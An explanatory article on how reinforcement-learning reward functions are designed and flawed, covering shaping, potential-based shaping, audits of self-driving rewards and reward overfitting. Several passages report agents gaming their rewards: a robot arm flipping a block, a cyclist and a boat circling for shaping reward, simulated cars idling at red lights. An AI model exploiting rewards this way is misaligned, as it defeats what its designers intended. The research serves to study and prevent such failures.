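# Hand-written and learned reward functions: how designers set rewards, and what is wrong with the practice

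## What a reward function is and how one is made

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving a number, the reward, after each one. A reward function is the code that computes the reward, and training changes the agent's behaviour to increase the total. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the field's standard textbook (Sutton and Barto, 2018), describes an office robot that collects empty drink cans. It earns +1 for each can, −3 whenever its battery runs flat and a person has to rescue it, and 0 the rest of the time. The robot learns from these rewards when to search for cans and when to recharge, so nobody has to program those choices.

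Someone still had to choose the 3, usually one engineer or a small team who wrote the reward function by hand and adjusted it until the trained agent behaved acceptably. Critics say that such a function contains its writers' mistakes, and also their personal judgements on matters where other people have a stake. These two complaints often appear together, but they concern different faults that need different fixes.

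### Designer error and designer subjectivity

Designer error means that the reward fails to express what its designer wanted. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, describe a robot arm that was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm instead flipped the red block over, which raises the bottom face and is much easier than stacking. Krakovna and colleagues point out that a fuller reward would also require the red block's top face to be above its bottom face and the bottom face to line up with the top of the blue block, but a designer can easily leave out one of these requirements.

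Designer subjectivity means that the reward expresses exactly what its designer wanted, but other people would reasonably want something else. Suppose that when the can-collecting robot searches on a low battery, it gets stranded one time in ten and otherwise brings in two cans. If the designer counts a rescue as a loss of three cans, the search is worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 cans, considering that decision alone, so the robot should go. The colleague who has to leave her desk to fetch it may count a rescue as a loss of thirty cans. The same search is then worth 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 30 = −1.2 cans, and the robot should head for its charger. Neither of them has made a mistake. They value her time differently, and the robot uses the designer's valuation.

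A rough way to tell the faults apart is to show the designer what the reward leads to. The fault was an error if the designer says "that isn't what I meant", and subjectivity if the designer is content but someone else objects. Testing and inspection can uncover an error because the behaviour can be compared with what the designer intended. More inspection by the same designer won't correct subjectivity, because the designer is almost sure to like the result. Correcting it takes other people's judgements and some way of combining them when they conflict.

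The people with an interest in how a self-driving car behaves include passengers, pedestrians, cyclists, nearby residents, manufacturers, regulators and research funders, according to Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*. They expect the right balance between these interests to differ by region. They looked for research on how to measure whether a reward function conforms to the interests of such a group and found none.

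*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), which compares programs that write reward functions automatically, offers a small piece of evidence about how much people disagree. Two of its authors watched clips of trained simulated robots and rated whether each robot had completed the task and whether it had done so in a natural way. Their ratings correlated at 0.83 for completion but, as one would expect, less for naturalness, at 0.54. These figures prove little about the public at large, because the two raters work on the same project and naturalness is less contentious than how to divide risk between a driver and a cyclist.

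### Policy, return and task metric

The rule by which a trained agent chooses its action in each situation is its policy. When an agent follows a policy through one run of a task, it collects a sequence of rewards, and the sum of that sequence is the return:

G = R₁ + R₂ + R₃ + … + R_T

Here T is the last step of the run. Some tasks have no natural last step, and a plain sum could then grow without limit, so designers commonly shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1:

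G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts for about 37 per cent as much as the same reward now. Chance affects most tasks, so training aims to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over many runs.

Designing a reward function assumes what Sutton and Barto call the reward hypothesis, that all we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single number. This is easy to apply to chess but harder to apply to driving. Knox and colleagues list progress towards the destination, time, collisions, obedience to the law, fuel, wear on the vehicle, the passengers' experience and effects on everyone outside the car. Each of these is an attribute of the reward. The designer has to measure every attribute and combine the measurements into one number, most often by multiplying each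 by a weight and adding the results. The weights determine, for example, how much delay is worth accepting for a given reduction in risk.

The designer also needs a task metric, which is a way to judge the finished policy. Knox and colleagues write it as J(π), a score for a policy π. In chess the metric and the return can be the same, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Often they differ, and then a policy can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, an engineer may train a car on a reward with half a dozen weighted terms and then judge the car by whether it reaches the destination without a crash.

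### The reward design problem

Which reward should a designer choose, then, if it need not be the metric itself? Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, gave a formal answer in the course of asking how evolution could have equipped animals with theirs. They start from a learning agent, a set of candidate reward functions, a range of environments and a fitness function that scores the agent's whole history. The optimal reward function is the candidate under which the agent, learning in environments drawn from that range, achieves the highest expected fitness. An engineer can put the task metric in the place of fitness and the finished policy in the place of the whole history. That gives the reward design problem:

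r* = the reward r that makes J(π_r) largest

where π_r is the policy that the learning algorithm arrives at when it trains on r. Nothing in this requires r* to equal the metric. One might expect it to anyway. If you want food, reward food.

Singh and colleagues tested that expectation on a simulated creature in a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. One corner held food and another held water, and these corners changed from one environment to the next. The creature's fitness rose by one for each time step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness directly, but the creature could not eat while thirsty, and after a drink its thirst returned with probability 0.1 on every step. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst. The creature learned under each function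 for 75,000 steps.

Many of those functions beat every reward based on fitness alone. The best one gave −0.05 for being hungry and thirsty, −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, 1.0 for being fed but thirsty, and 0.5 for being neither. It therefore penalized thirst by 0.04 while the creature was hungry, although thirst was not part of the fitness function. Every reward that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way, but only a narrow range of penalties worked well. Rewards that penalized thirst too heavily kept the creature well watered but lowered its fitness.

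A designer would be unlikely to guess 0.04. Singh and colleagues found it by exhaustive search, which is practical in a grid of thirty-six squares but not where each candidate reward takes days of training to test. In the formula, π_r depends on the learning algorithm as well as the reward, so the best reward for one learner may be a poor one for another.

### Sparse and dense rewards

The task metric often makes a bad reward because it is almost always zero. For example, it might give 1 for success and 0 for everything else. Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) observe in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that a reward that exactly matches the true task metric is often sparse in this way, and hard to learn from.

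Suppose a task takes ten moves, with four options for each, and only one sequence succeeds. An agent that starts by moving at random will succeed about once in a million attempts (4¹⁰ is 1,048,576). Until it does, every attempt earns zero reward, so the algorithm cannot rank one attempt above another. After a success, the algorithm must still work out which moves deserve the credit. Knox and colleagues note that in driving, much of a trip's value becomes clear only at its end, minutes or hours after the decisions that produced it.

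Designers turn to dense rewards, which the agent receives at many steps, so that it gets useful feedback from its first attempts. It might gain reward for getting closer to the goal or staying upright, and lose a little for jerky motion. But a dense reward matches the task less closely. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* treats this trade-off as the central difficulty of reward design. The extremes are rewards that are easy to learn from but match the designer's intent poorly, and rewards that match it well but give the agent too little feedback.

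### The textbook rule

The textbooks firmly favor rewarding the result over rewarding steps toward it. Sutton and Barto describe the reward as a way to tell the agent "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". In their example, a chess program should earn reward only for winning, because a program that also earns reward for taking pieces might find a way to take them while losing the game. Russell and Norvig's standard AI textbook gives nearly the same advice. A designer who knows something useful about how to do the task can put that knowledge elsewhere, such as in the agent's starting policy or its initial estimates of how much reward each situation will lead to.

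The thirsty creature did best when its reward included a penalty for thirst, even though drinking is a means to eating and so counts as a "how". This need not contradict the rule. Following the rule preserves the policy that would be best if the agent could learn without limit, but the creature had only 75,000 steps and a simple learning algorithm. A hint in the reward may help such a learner more than a faithful statement of the goal. Designers who break the rule are therefore not always wrong, but they are taking a risk, and its size depends on the form of the hint.

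### Reward shaping, and a safe way to do it

The practice of adding such hints is reward shaping. The agent receives the true reward plus a shaping reward for behaviour that looks helpful.

Suppose an agent on a grid starts five steps from a goal that lies above it and to the right. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 10 and ends the run. To speed up learning, the designer adds +1 for every step towards the goal and nothing for a step away. Walking straight there now earns 5 + 10 = 15. But the agent can also go right, up, left and down, which brings it back to where it started. Two of those four steps are towards the goal, so each lap earns 2. In a run of 1,000 steps, the agent can complete 250 laps and earn 500. Discounting does not fix this. With γ = 0.99, the direct walk is worth about 14.5 and endless circling about 50.5, so the best policy for this reward never reaches the goal.

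Agents have exploited shaping rewards in practice. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal, and it learned to ride in loops, collecting the reward on each pass. Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent that steered a boat in the game Coast Runners and received a shaping reward for hitting green blocks along the course. The policy that earned the most reward was to circle through the same blocks repeatedly without finishing the race. Such failures are easy to notice. Knox and colleagues worry more about cases where the designer sees that shaping speeds up learning but doesn't notice that it also lowers the best performance the agent can reach.

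The mistake in the grid was to pay for progress without charging for its loss. Ng, Harada and Russell found the general repair in 1999, and *Bootstrapped Reward Shaping* (2025) calls their method a breakthrough after earlier attempts with unpredictable results. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, which is high for promising states and low for unpromising ones. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping reward is

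F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the grid, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal, so that the start has potential −5 and the goal has potential 0. With γ = 1, a step from distance 5 to distance 4 earns −4 − (−5) = +1, as before. A step from distance 4 back to distance 5 earns −5 − (−4) = −1, where before it earned nothing. The lap that earned 2 before now earns 1 + 1 − 1 − 1 = 0.

The same holds for any loop, because the intermediate potentials cancel. Over a whole run the shaping rewards add up to

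[Φ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + [Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_T₋₁)] = Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

which depends only on where the run began and where it ended. Every route from the start to the goal collects the same bonus of 5, so the bonus cannot make a worse route look better than a good one. With γ below 1 the sum becomes γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), and the conclusion survives. At γ = 0.99 a single lap does earn a little, about 0.2, but an endless series of laps adds up to 5, exactly the shaping reward of the direct walk, and the circling agent never gets the 10. One precaution is necessary: every state in which a run can end must have potential zero, or the agent could gain by choosing where or when to stop.

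Ng, Harada and Russell proved that shaping of this form does not change which policies are best. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the result by describing every change to a reward that leaves the best policies the same.

The guarantee covers the best policies but doesn't cover the speed of learning, and a badly chosen potential can slow an agent down. Devidze (2024), in *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, therefore treats invariance as only one of three properties to look for in a designed reward, along with interpretability and informativeness (roughly, how much the signal helps the agent learn). Potential-based shaping also doesn't correct flaws in the true reward. If the designer rewards the height of the wrong face of a Lego block, so that the best policy is to flip the block, shaping will preserve that policy.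 A designer can also only shape safely if somebody has separately written down the true reward, which may not have happened for a task like driving.

### The trial-and-error loop

In practice most designers do not solve the reward design problem formally or prove anything about their shaping terms. Booth and colleagues describe the typical dense reward as the product of an ad hoc search by an expert. The loop runs like this:

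1. Write a reward function, with a term for each thing that seems to matter and a first guess at its weight.
2. Train a policy on it.
3. Watch the trained policy, and compute the task metric if there is one.
4. Decide which term is to blame for whatever looks wrong, and change it.
5. Train again, and carry on until the behaviour is acceptable or the time runs out.

For a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere, Sutton and Barto suggest a reward of +1 for each object placed and a small penalty at each moment for jerky motion. They don't give the size of the penalty. Suppose the designer starts with 0.1 per unit of jerkiness, and a typical movement adds up to 15 units. Each object then earns 1 but brings a penalty of 1.5, so the trained arm stays still. The designer cuts the penalty to 0.01 per unit, or 0.15 per object, and the arm moves but throws things about. At 0.03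 it looks reasonably smooth, and the designer stops there.

The designer is searching for r* by hand, and has tried three candidates out of an unlimited number, with one learning algorithm. The metric was partly the designer's own judgement of what counted as "reasonably smooth". Someone who had to work next to the arm, or who paid for the breakages, might have gone on to 0.05. The designer can make a mistake at step 1 by leaving something out, and at step 4 by blaming the wrong term. The subjective choices are mostly at steps 3 and 5, where the designer decides what counts as wrong and what counts as acceptable.

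Knox and colleagues report, from experience rather than from a survey, that people commonly evaluate rewards by judging the trained policies subjectively and considering what in the reward might have caused behaviour they dislike. They had found no formal account of the practice, and they say it varies a lot between designers. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* records a joke name for it, "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard procedure by which a computer improves a model in small steps.

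The rewards described so far are hand-written, meaning that a person sets their terms and weights in code. A learned reward is one that a program fits to data from people, such as demonstrations of the task or comparisons between two attempts at it. The agent trains on a learned reward in the same way, but the designer now chooses which people to ask, what to ask them and how to fit a function to their answers.

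## Faults in published reward functions for self-driving cars

Knox and colleagues audited the reward functions in published research on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. They first posted the audit in 2021, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* published it in 2023. The 19 publications it covers are all those they could find from leading venues in robotics and machine learning, plus some from respected venues that specialise in driving. They arbitrarily picked 10 of the 19 for closer study and wrote to the authors for details missing from the papers.

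Knox and colleagues applied eight checks, most of which need only the reward function and some arithmetic. They consider a reward flawed if it fails any of these four:

- **Unsafe shaping.** The reward contains hints about how to drive, and the designers have no good reason to think the hints are harmless.
- **Wrong preference order.** People agree that one drive is better than another, but the worse drive earns more.
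- **Wrong risk tolerance.** The reward favours gambles that people would refuse.
- **Learnable loopholes.** Trained policies behave badly in a way that the reward encourages.

They treat failure on the other four as a warning:

- **Missing attributes.** The reward ignores something that matters, such as the passengers' comfort.
- **Redundant attributes.** Two terms count the same outcome, as when one penalizes collisions and another penalizes repair costs.
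- **Trial-and-error design.** The designers tuned the reward to improve what their agent learned.
- **Incomplete specification.** The paper omits details that a reader would need to reconstruct the task.

### Hints about how to drive

Thirteen of the 19 rewards clearly included shaping, and another two arguably did. Some gave the car reward for overtaking or for keeping its distance from other vehicles. Others penalized it for leaving the centre of its lane, changing lanes, turning the wheel or having its turn signal on. Most of these terms encourage habits that are reasonable in general but wrong in some situations. For example, a penalty for changing lanes discourages the car from moving away from a pedestrian beside the lane who starts behaving unpredictably.

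Even a term that belongs in the reward, such as fuel cost, discourages hard acceleration when accelerating would avoid a crash. But Knox and colleagues argue that a correctly weighted fuel term would be far too small to matter next to a collision, and that giving up some of one real goal to get more of another can make the drive better overall. Lane-centring isn't a real goal, so a car can collect more reward for it while the drive gets worse on everything people care about.

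Deciding which terms are shaping takes some judgement, because nobody has written down the true reward for driving. One of the two doubtful rewards encouraged the car to keep to the right when that lane was free, which the law requires in some US states but not in others.

Eight of the thirteen shaped rewards were among the ten that Knox and colleagues studied closely. None of the eight papers separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed a guarantee like the one potential-based shaping offers. Two acknowledged using shaping. Only one of those, about a racing game, mentioned a drawback: its cars took poor lines around the track partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

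Only three of the eight papers reported the return that their trained policies earned. Without the return, a reader can't tell whether a policy crashes often because the algorithm failed to maximise the reward or because the reward function doesn't penalise crashes enough.

### When a crash earns more than staying parked

For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. They presume that any stakeholder would prefer the car to stay parked. They could estimate the return in both cases for nine of the ten reward functions, since a collision appeared to be impossible in the remaining task. Seven of the nine gave the crash a higher return than staying parked.

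When a reward function scores a drive that ends in a crash above staying parked, the usual cause is that the car earns reward at every step for moving and the crash penalty is too small to cancel that reward. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, give a toy example in which a car earns +1 for each of four stretches of progress and then −1 for crashing, for a total of +3, while a parked car gets 0.

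The published rewards were often more lopsided than that. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka designed one in 2019 for a simulated roundabout. At a steady 5 metres per second, the car earned 5 points every tenth of a second, less 0.1 for the time taken. A collision cost 10 points, so the car could earn back the cost of a crash in about a fifth of a second. Knox and colleagues assumed a route of 125 metres, which gives these returns:

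| Drive | Return |
|---|---|
| Reaches the destination | 1,225 |
| Crashes halfway | 601.5 |
| Stays parked until time runs out | −50 |

Parking would score higher than crashing only if the collision penalty were above 661. A longer route would require a larger penalty, because the car would have accumulated more reward by the halfway point.

Arriving safely still earns the most under such a reward, so a perfect driver would not crash on purpose. Ranking a crash halfway above staying at home matters when the car cannot be sure of arriving. If the road is icy and a collision is likely, a sensible driver stays at home, but setting out earns more under this reward even if a crash is certain. This seems clearly to be a designer error, since presumably none of the designers wanted it.

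### How much risk a reward accepts

The two remaining rewards put the drives in the right order, but a reward can do that and still be reckless. To measure this, Knox and colleagues asked how likely a safe arrival has to be before driving earns as much, on average, as staying parked. They call this probability the indifference point. If p is the probability of arriving and 1 − p the probability of crashing halfway, it is the p that solves

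return of parked = p × (return of arriving) + (1 − p) × (return of crashing)

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose arriving earns +10, staying parked earns 0 and crashing earns −40. Then

0 = 10p − 40(1 − p)

so 50p = 40 and p = 0.8. At that point the car completes four trips for every crash. It also covers half a route on the trip that ends in the crash, which makes 4.5 route lengths per collision. On a 1 km route, that is one collision every 4.5 km. This reward would therefore favour putting a car on the road if it crashed every 5 km, although the crash penalty is four times the reward for arriving.

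The published reward functions did worse. Two had passed the previous check. One, for turning at an intersection, gave +1 for getting across, −10 for a collision and a small penalty for time taken. Its indifference point was 0.83, or one collision every 0.11 km. The other, from LeTS-Drive, a system for driving through crowds, had an indifference point of 0.96 on routes of about 40 metres, or one collision every 1.02 km, which made it the most cautious of the nine.

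For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how often a drunk teenager would crash. They took the rate of police-reported collisions for American 16–17-year-olds and multiplied it by 37, an estimate of how much more often people crash when they are over the legal alcohol limit. American law lets 16-year-olds drive but forbids drunk driving, so the crash rate society will accept should lie somewhere between the sober teenager's and the drunk one's. None of the nine reward functions set a stricter safety standard than the drunk teenager's driving. Even under the strictest, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager would have been acceptable.

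The comparison is rough, because drivers don't report every bump to the police and a simulator counts all of them. People may also reasonably disagree about how many kilometres per collision are acceptable, so a reward could fail this check because of its designer's opinion rather than a mistake. But neither point can explain a gap as wide as 2,000.

### The car that never moves

In the invented example, designers would have to change the reward for a crash from −40 to about −20,000 to require 2,000 km per collision, which is roughly the rate for drunk teenage drivers.

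The designers have a serious defence for a small crash penalty, which is that an untrained car crashes most of the time. Suppose it reaches its destination on one trip in ten, for a reward of 10, and crashes on the rest. With a crash at −40, driving earns an average of 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 40 = −35, and staying parked earns 0. The algorithm correctly learns that the car isn't good enough to drive, so the car stays parked and gets no more practice. With a crash at −1, driving earns +0.1 on average, so the car keeps driving and can improve.

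Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they reject a lenient reward as the solution. The penalty that keeps a beginner driving is too small for a competent driver, so no single lenient value is right throughout training. They suggest giving the car a better policy to start from, or writing down the true reward with a realistic crash penalty and treating leniency as temporary shaping. The penalty would start small and rise to its true value as the car improved. If the invented car arrived on 99 trips in 100, the crash penalty could be 900 and driving would still have an average reward of 0.9.

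This reply seems right in principle, and Knox and colleagues list gradually withdrawing shaping among the recognised safe methods. But they don't test it on a driving task in their audit, and they leave it to future work to show that a car can learn from a reward that passes their checks.

### How the designers arrived at their rewards

Knox and colleagues studied ten teams closely, and eight of them explained how they had designed their rewards. All eight had started from a weighted sum and tuned it by trial and error.

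Knox and colleagues object to changing a reward function until a learning algorithm does well, because the reward function defines the problem and the algorithm is a candidate solution. The practice is like rewriting an exam until a particular student passes. It also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, because the one used to tune the reward has an advantage over the others tested on it. The finished reward may also work badly with a different algorithm or a longer training run, and later experiments measured this risk.

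"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" accepts two kinds of trial and error. A designer may tune a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, since shaping is part of solving the task. A designer may also watch a trained car, realise that the task metric left something out, and change the true reward to match the corrected metric. For example, if the car brakes so late that it frightens its passengers, the designer may decide that the metric should include their experience. Such a change is acceptable if the designer has learned something about what people want from the car, rather than only what makes this algorithm score well.

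Trial-and-error tuning probably removed some faults from these reward functions. Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, such as cars circling forever to collect reward, and they suggest that designers would have noticed these and tuned them away. Tuning is less likely to expose a reward function that weighs risk badly. A designer who watches cars complete their routes doesn't learn whether the same reward would favor driving on a day when the car should stay parked.

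Other researchers would also have struggled to check these rewards from the papers alone. Only one of the ten papers gave the full reward function, the discount factor, the conditions that end a run and the length of a time step. These details can change what a reward means. In one highway task, a car earned up to 1 point per step for speed and lost 10 for a collision. A collision therefore cancelled the most it could earn from speed in ten steps, which is a third of a second at thirty steps per second but ten seconds at one step per second. The paper's first author didn't know how long a step lasted in simulated time, so Knox and colleagues assumed thirty steps per second.

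They had to make other assumptions too. They generally used a 1 km route where a paper didn't give the length, and they added up rewards without discounting, although nearly all the papers discounted during training. They expect different assumptions would change the figures but not the overall result. That is plausible for the roundabout, where the crash scored more than 650 points higher than parking.

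The sample is a more important limit. All 19 papers come from one field and date from 2017 to 2020, and most of the cars existed only in simulators. One of the seven rewards that favoured a crash was for the racing game, where road standards don't apply. Without it, six of the remaining eight rewards favoured a crash.

### Has practice changed?

Later reviews suggest that these habits have lasted. In *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024) found that most of the driving rewards they examined were plain sums, which gave safety no priority over progress. Others used hand-tuned weights. Designers often set one fixed penalty for every collision, so a slow bump drew the same penalty as hitting a pedestrian at speed. Nine of the papers left out comfort. The sample includes several papers that Knox and colleagues had audited, so the review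 is only partly new evidence.

*A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) covers about 100 papers that used CARLA, a popular driving simulator. It lists nearly forty whose rewards penalized the car for straying from the lane centre or its planned path, making this one of the most common terms. Both reviews list reward terms but don't work out which drives would earn more, so you can't tell from them how many of the newer rewards would favour crashing over staying parked.

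Papers from 2026 still have faults that the audit criticised. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds a lane-centre penalty to terms for progress, speed and how the run ends. *An LLM-Explainable DRL Framework for Passenger-Directed Autonomous Driving* (2026), about a car that takes requests from its passengers, sets a reward of 2 for good behaviour and penalties of 10 for unsafe behaviour and 50 for severe violations. These values were chosen "after empirical fine-tuning". Simpler rewards are also in use. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trains two identical networks, one on a reward that covers only collisions, leaving the road and reaching the goal, and the other on a reward with added terms for comfort, lane position, speed and more.

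Some researchers know the criticism of reward shaping and still use it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) quotes the audit's version of the textbook rule about rewarding results. It also gives an example of the harm shaping can do, in which a car rewarded for both lane-keeping and safety may end up crawling behind slower traffic. It still concludes that shaping "remains effective" and is worth using, with care, until there is a better method.

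The eight checks have not become routine either. Abouelazm and colleagues found no other framework for validating a driving reward, but they consider the checks hard to apply because nobody can search by hand through everything a reward might encourage in real traffic. Their objection is fair for loopholes, but comparing a crash with staying parked takes only a few lines of arithmetic.

Software can find some of these faults. *Model Checking for Reinforcement Learning in Autonomous Driving* (2024) builds a formal model of a car and its reward, then uses a program to examine every state the model can reach. One test checks whether the car can ever gain net reward while it is too close to an obstacle. If it can, the program returns an example, and the designer can repair the reward before training starts. The test covers only reward gained while the car is in danger, so it wouldn't by itself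 catch a car that had earned enough beforehand to make up for a crash.

### A simpler reward, and the same test

*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that driving can do without most of the hints. It starts from the reward used in Roach, a well-known driving system, which scores the car on how well it matches a desired speed, position and direction. The desired speed at a red light is zero, so a stationary car gets the full speed reward. Because red lights in CARLA last much longer than green ones, some cars learned to exploit this by sitting through the green and waiting for the next red.

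Jaeger and colleagues replaced earlier reward functions with one that rewards the car only for the percentage of the route it completes. Lesser violations, such as speeding, reduce the reward while they last, and a collision ends the run. The total reward cannot exceed 100, so the car gains nothing by waiting at lights.

They compared the two rewards by driving score, the percentage of the route completed with a reduction for each violation. The results depended on the batch size, which is how many recorded steps the algorithm uses for each small update to the policy:

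| Reward | Score with batches of 256 | Score with batches of 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Route completion | 21 | 38 |

At the usual batch size the hints helped, which explains why designers kept using them. With larger batches, training with the Roach reward got stuck on a policy of not driving at all on many routes, while the simple reward did better than before. Larger batches also make it practical to train on far more data. After 300 million steps, a policy trained with the simple reward scored 64. Roach with its original settings scored 22, and a planner hand-programmed with rules for CARLA's particular scenarios scored 73. Rewarding the result, as textbooks advise, therefore worked well here, but only for a team that could train on a large scale.

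The new reward still fails the crash test. A collision subtracts 1 point and ends the run, so a car that drives perfectly and crashes halfway earns 50 − 1 = 49, while a parked car earns 0. Jaeger and colleagues deliberately kept the penalty small so that, early in training, the car wouldn't score lower by driving than by staying parked. This is the same defence as before, and they don't raise the penalty later in training.

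They also wanted the reward and the driving score to have the same best policy, and both are highest when the car completes the route without a violation. But the driving score has the same fault as the reward. A crash only reduces the credit for the route, so completing half the route with a collision still scores more than staying parked. nuPlan, the other simulator they used, sets the whole score to zero after a collision, so a crash there can never score higher than staying parked.

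## What experts do when they tune a reward function

All eight driving teams that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had tuned their rewards by trial and error. Booth and colleagues surveyed a broader group of 24 practitioners from two American research universities and the AI research divisions of two Fortune 500 companies. All had designed a reward function in the past year, and half had most recently designed one for a robotics task. Twenty-two of the 24 had used trial and error to refine their latest reward.

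The practitioners could give more than one answer to each of the other questions. Fifteen had started from a reward that someone else had written, fifteen from their own intuition about how the agent would learn, and only ten from a performance objective for the task. To judge a reward, 18 watched the agent after training and 15 plotted a performance metric. Two used the reward function to score example runs. That check needs no training, and it is the one that would catch a driving reward that scores a crash above staying parked.

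Thirteen of the 24 volunteers had changed a reward because the agent's performance had levelled off too low, and seven because the agent had found a loophole. Closing a loophole brings the reward closer to what the designer meant, but changing the reward to help a stuck agent may not. Such a small sample of volunteers can't give a precise percentage for the whole field, but it leaves little doubt that trial and error is normal.

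### A task with four numbers

Booth and colleagues wanted to find out how trial and error affects a reward, so they needed a task that had a known metric and was small enough to train thousands of agents on. They adapted Singh and colleagues' grid world, in which a creature can't eat while thirsty and has a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again on every step. They called their version Hungry Thirsty. On each step the creature moves one square, eats, or drinks. It is hungry unless it has just eaten. A run lasts 200 steps, and the task metric is again the number of steps on which the creature isn't hungry.

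A reward in this world consists of four numbers, [a, b, c, d], one for each state the creature can be in:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| **Hungry** | a | b |
| **Fed** | c | d |

The task metric, written as a reward, is [0, 0, 1, 1]. Many algorithms learn faster if the reward function also rewards not being thirsty or penalizes hunger. A designer therefore has a reason to depart from the metric, but can get the reward wrong in doing so.

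### Reward overfitting

In statistics, a model overfits when it matches the data used to build it better than a rival does but predicts new data worse. Booth and colleagues apply the idea to rewards. Let D₁ be the algorithm and settings that the designer used, and let D be a wider range of algorithms and settings. Write J(r, D) for the average task metric of the policies that agents learn from reward r under D. The reward r₁ is overfitted to D₁ if some other reward r₂ exists for which

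J(r₁, D₁) > J(r₂, D₁) but J(r₁, D) < J(r₂, D)

So r₁ wins under the designer's own conditions and loses under the wider range.

To see how common this might be, Booth and colleagues tested 5,196 rewards. They chose each of the four numbers from nine values between −1 and 1, and left out rewards that plainly favoured standing at the water and drinking. The agents learned by Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much return to expect from each action in each state. For each reward, they trained ten agents under each setting of the discount factor and learning rate. The learning rate is how far each new experience shifts the estimates in the table. An agent's score was the number of steps it spent fed throughout training, so a reward that led to slow learning scored badly even if the agent ended up competent.

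They also compared Q-learning with three algorithms that use neural networks. DDQN estimates returns much as Q-learning does, but with a network in place of the table. PPO and A2C adjust the policy directly. Training an agent with any of the three takes minutes, so this comparison covered only 107 reward functions, all written by participants in the expert study and valid in at least the easier layouts.

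If a good reward is good in every setting, the rewards should rank in roughly the same order in any two settings. A rank correlation measures how closely the two orders agree, with 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones.

| Settings compared | Rewards | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 5,196 | 0.07 |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.04 |
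| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 5,196 | 0.12 |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 5,196 | 0.11 |
| PPO and A2C | 107 | 0.25 |
| PPO and Q-learning | 107 | 0.13 |
| Other four pairs of algorithms | 107 | −0.08 to −0.01 |

Suppose you pick two rewards at random, learn which did better under the first setting, and guess that the same one will do better under the second. Ignoring ties, you would be right 52 per cent of the time with a correlation of 0.04 and 56 per cent with 0.12. For PPO and A2C, the exception, you would be right about 62 per cent of the time. Those two algorithms work in similar ways, so some agreement between them is unsurprising.

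The correlations probably overstate the problem. Chance affects every training run, so two rounds of training under identical settings wouldn't rank the rewards in exactly the same order. Booth and colleagues don't report that comparison, which would have shown how much of the disagreement is noise. Many of the 5,196 rewards were also too poor for any designer to keep, so their order matters little.

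In follow-up runs, which are firmer evidence, they took the three best rewards from one setting and tested them in a second setting against the reward that had done best there, with 1,000 runs for each. The second setting's own best reward did clearly better in 16 of 18 such comparisons.

### Two ways for a reward to stop working

A reward can work at one discount factor and fail at another. The reward [−0.05, −0.1, 1, 0.5], for example, kept the creature fed for about 99,000 of the 400,000 training steps when the discount factor was 0.99, but for only about 10,000 when it was 0.5.

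Rough arithmetic explains the collapse. Under this reward, a hungry creature loses 0.05 a step while it is thirsty and 0.1 a step once it has drunk. After drinking, it therefore loses an extra 0.05 a step until it reaches the food, which adds up to about 0.1 at a discount factor of 0.5. Eating is worth about 1, but each step of walking halves that value, so food five steps away is worth about 0.03 at the moment of drinking. The creature gets more reward by staying thirsty and never eating, unless the food is within about three steps.

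The reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], by contrast, does worse at the higher discount factor. It kept the creature fed for about 94,000 steps at a discount factor of 0.8 but only about 13,000 at 0.99. Its best policy is sensible at either value, because the only way to avoid losing a point is to be fed and not thirsty, so the problem must be in the learning. A likely reason is that an endless series of −1s adds up to −5 at 0.8 but −100 at 0.99, so at 0.99 the algorithm has to build up much larger estimates before it can tell good actions from bad ones.

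Booth and colleagues count both cases as overfitting. They acknowledge that the discount factor is formally part of the task, but they treat it as a setting because designers usually choose it to help the algorithm. The difference between the cases still matters to anyone repairing the reward. At a discount factor of 0.5, the wrong behaviour is optimal under the first reward, so improving the algorithm won't help. Under the second reward, the right behaviour is optimal, but Q-learning is slow to learn it.

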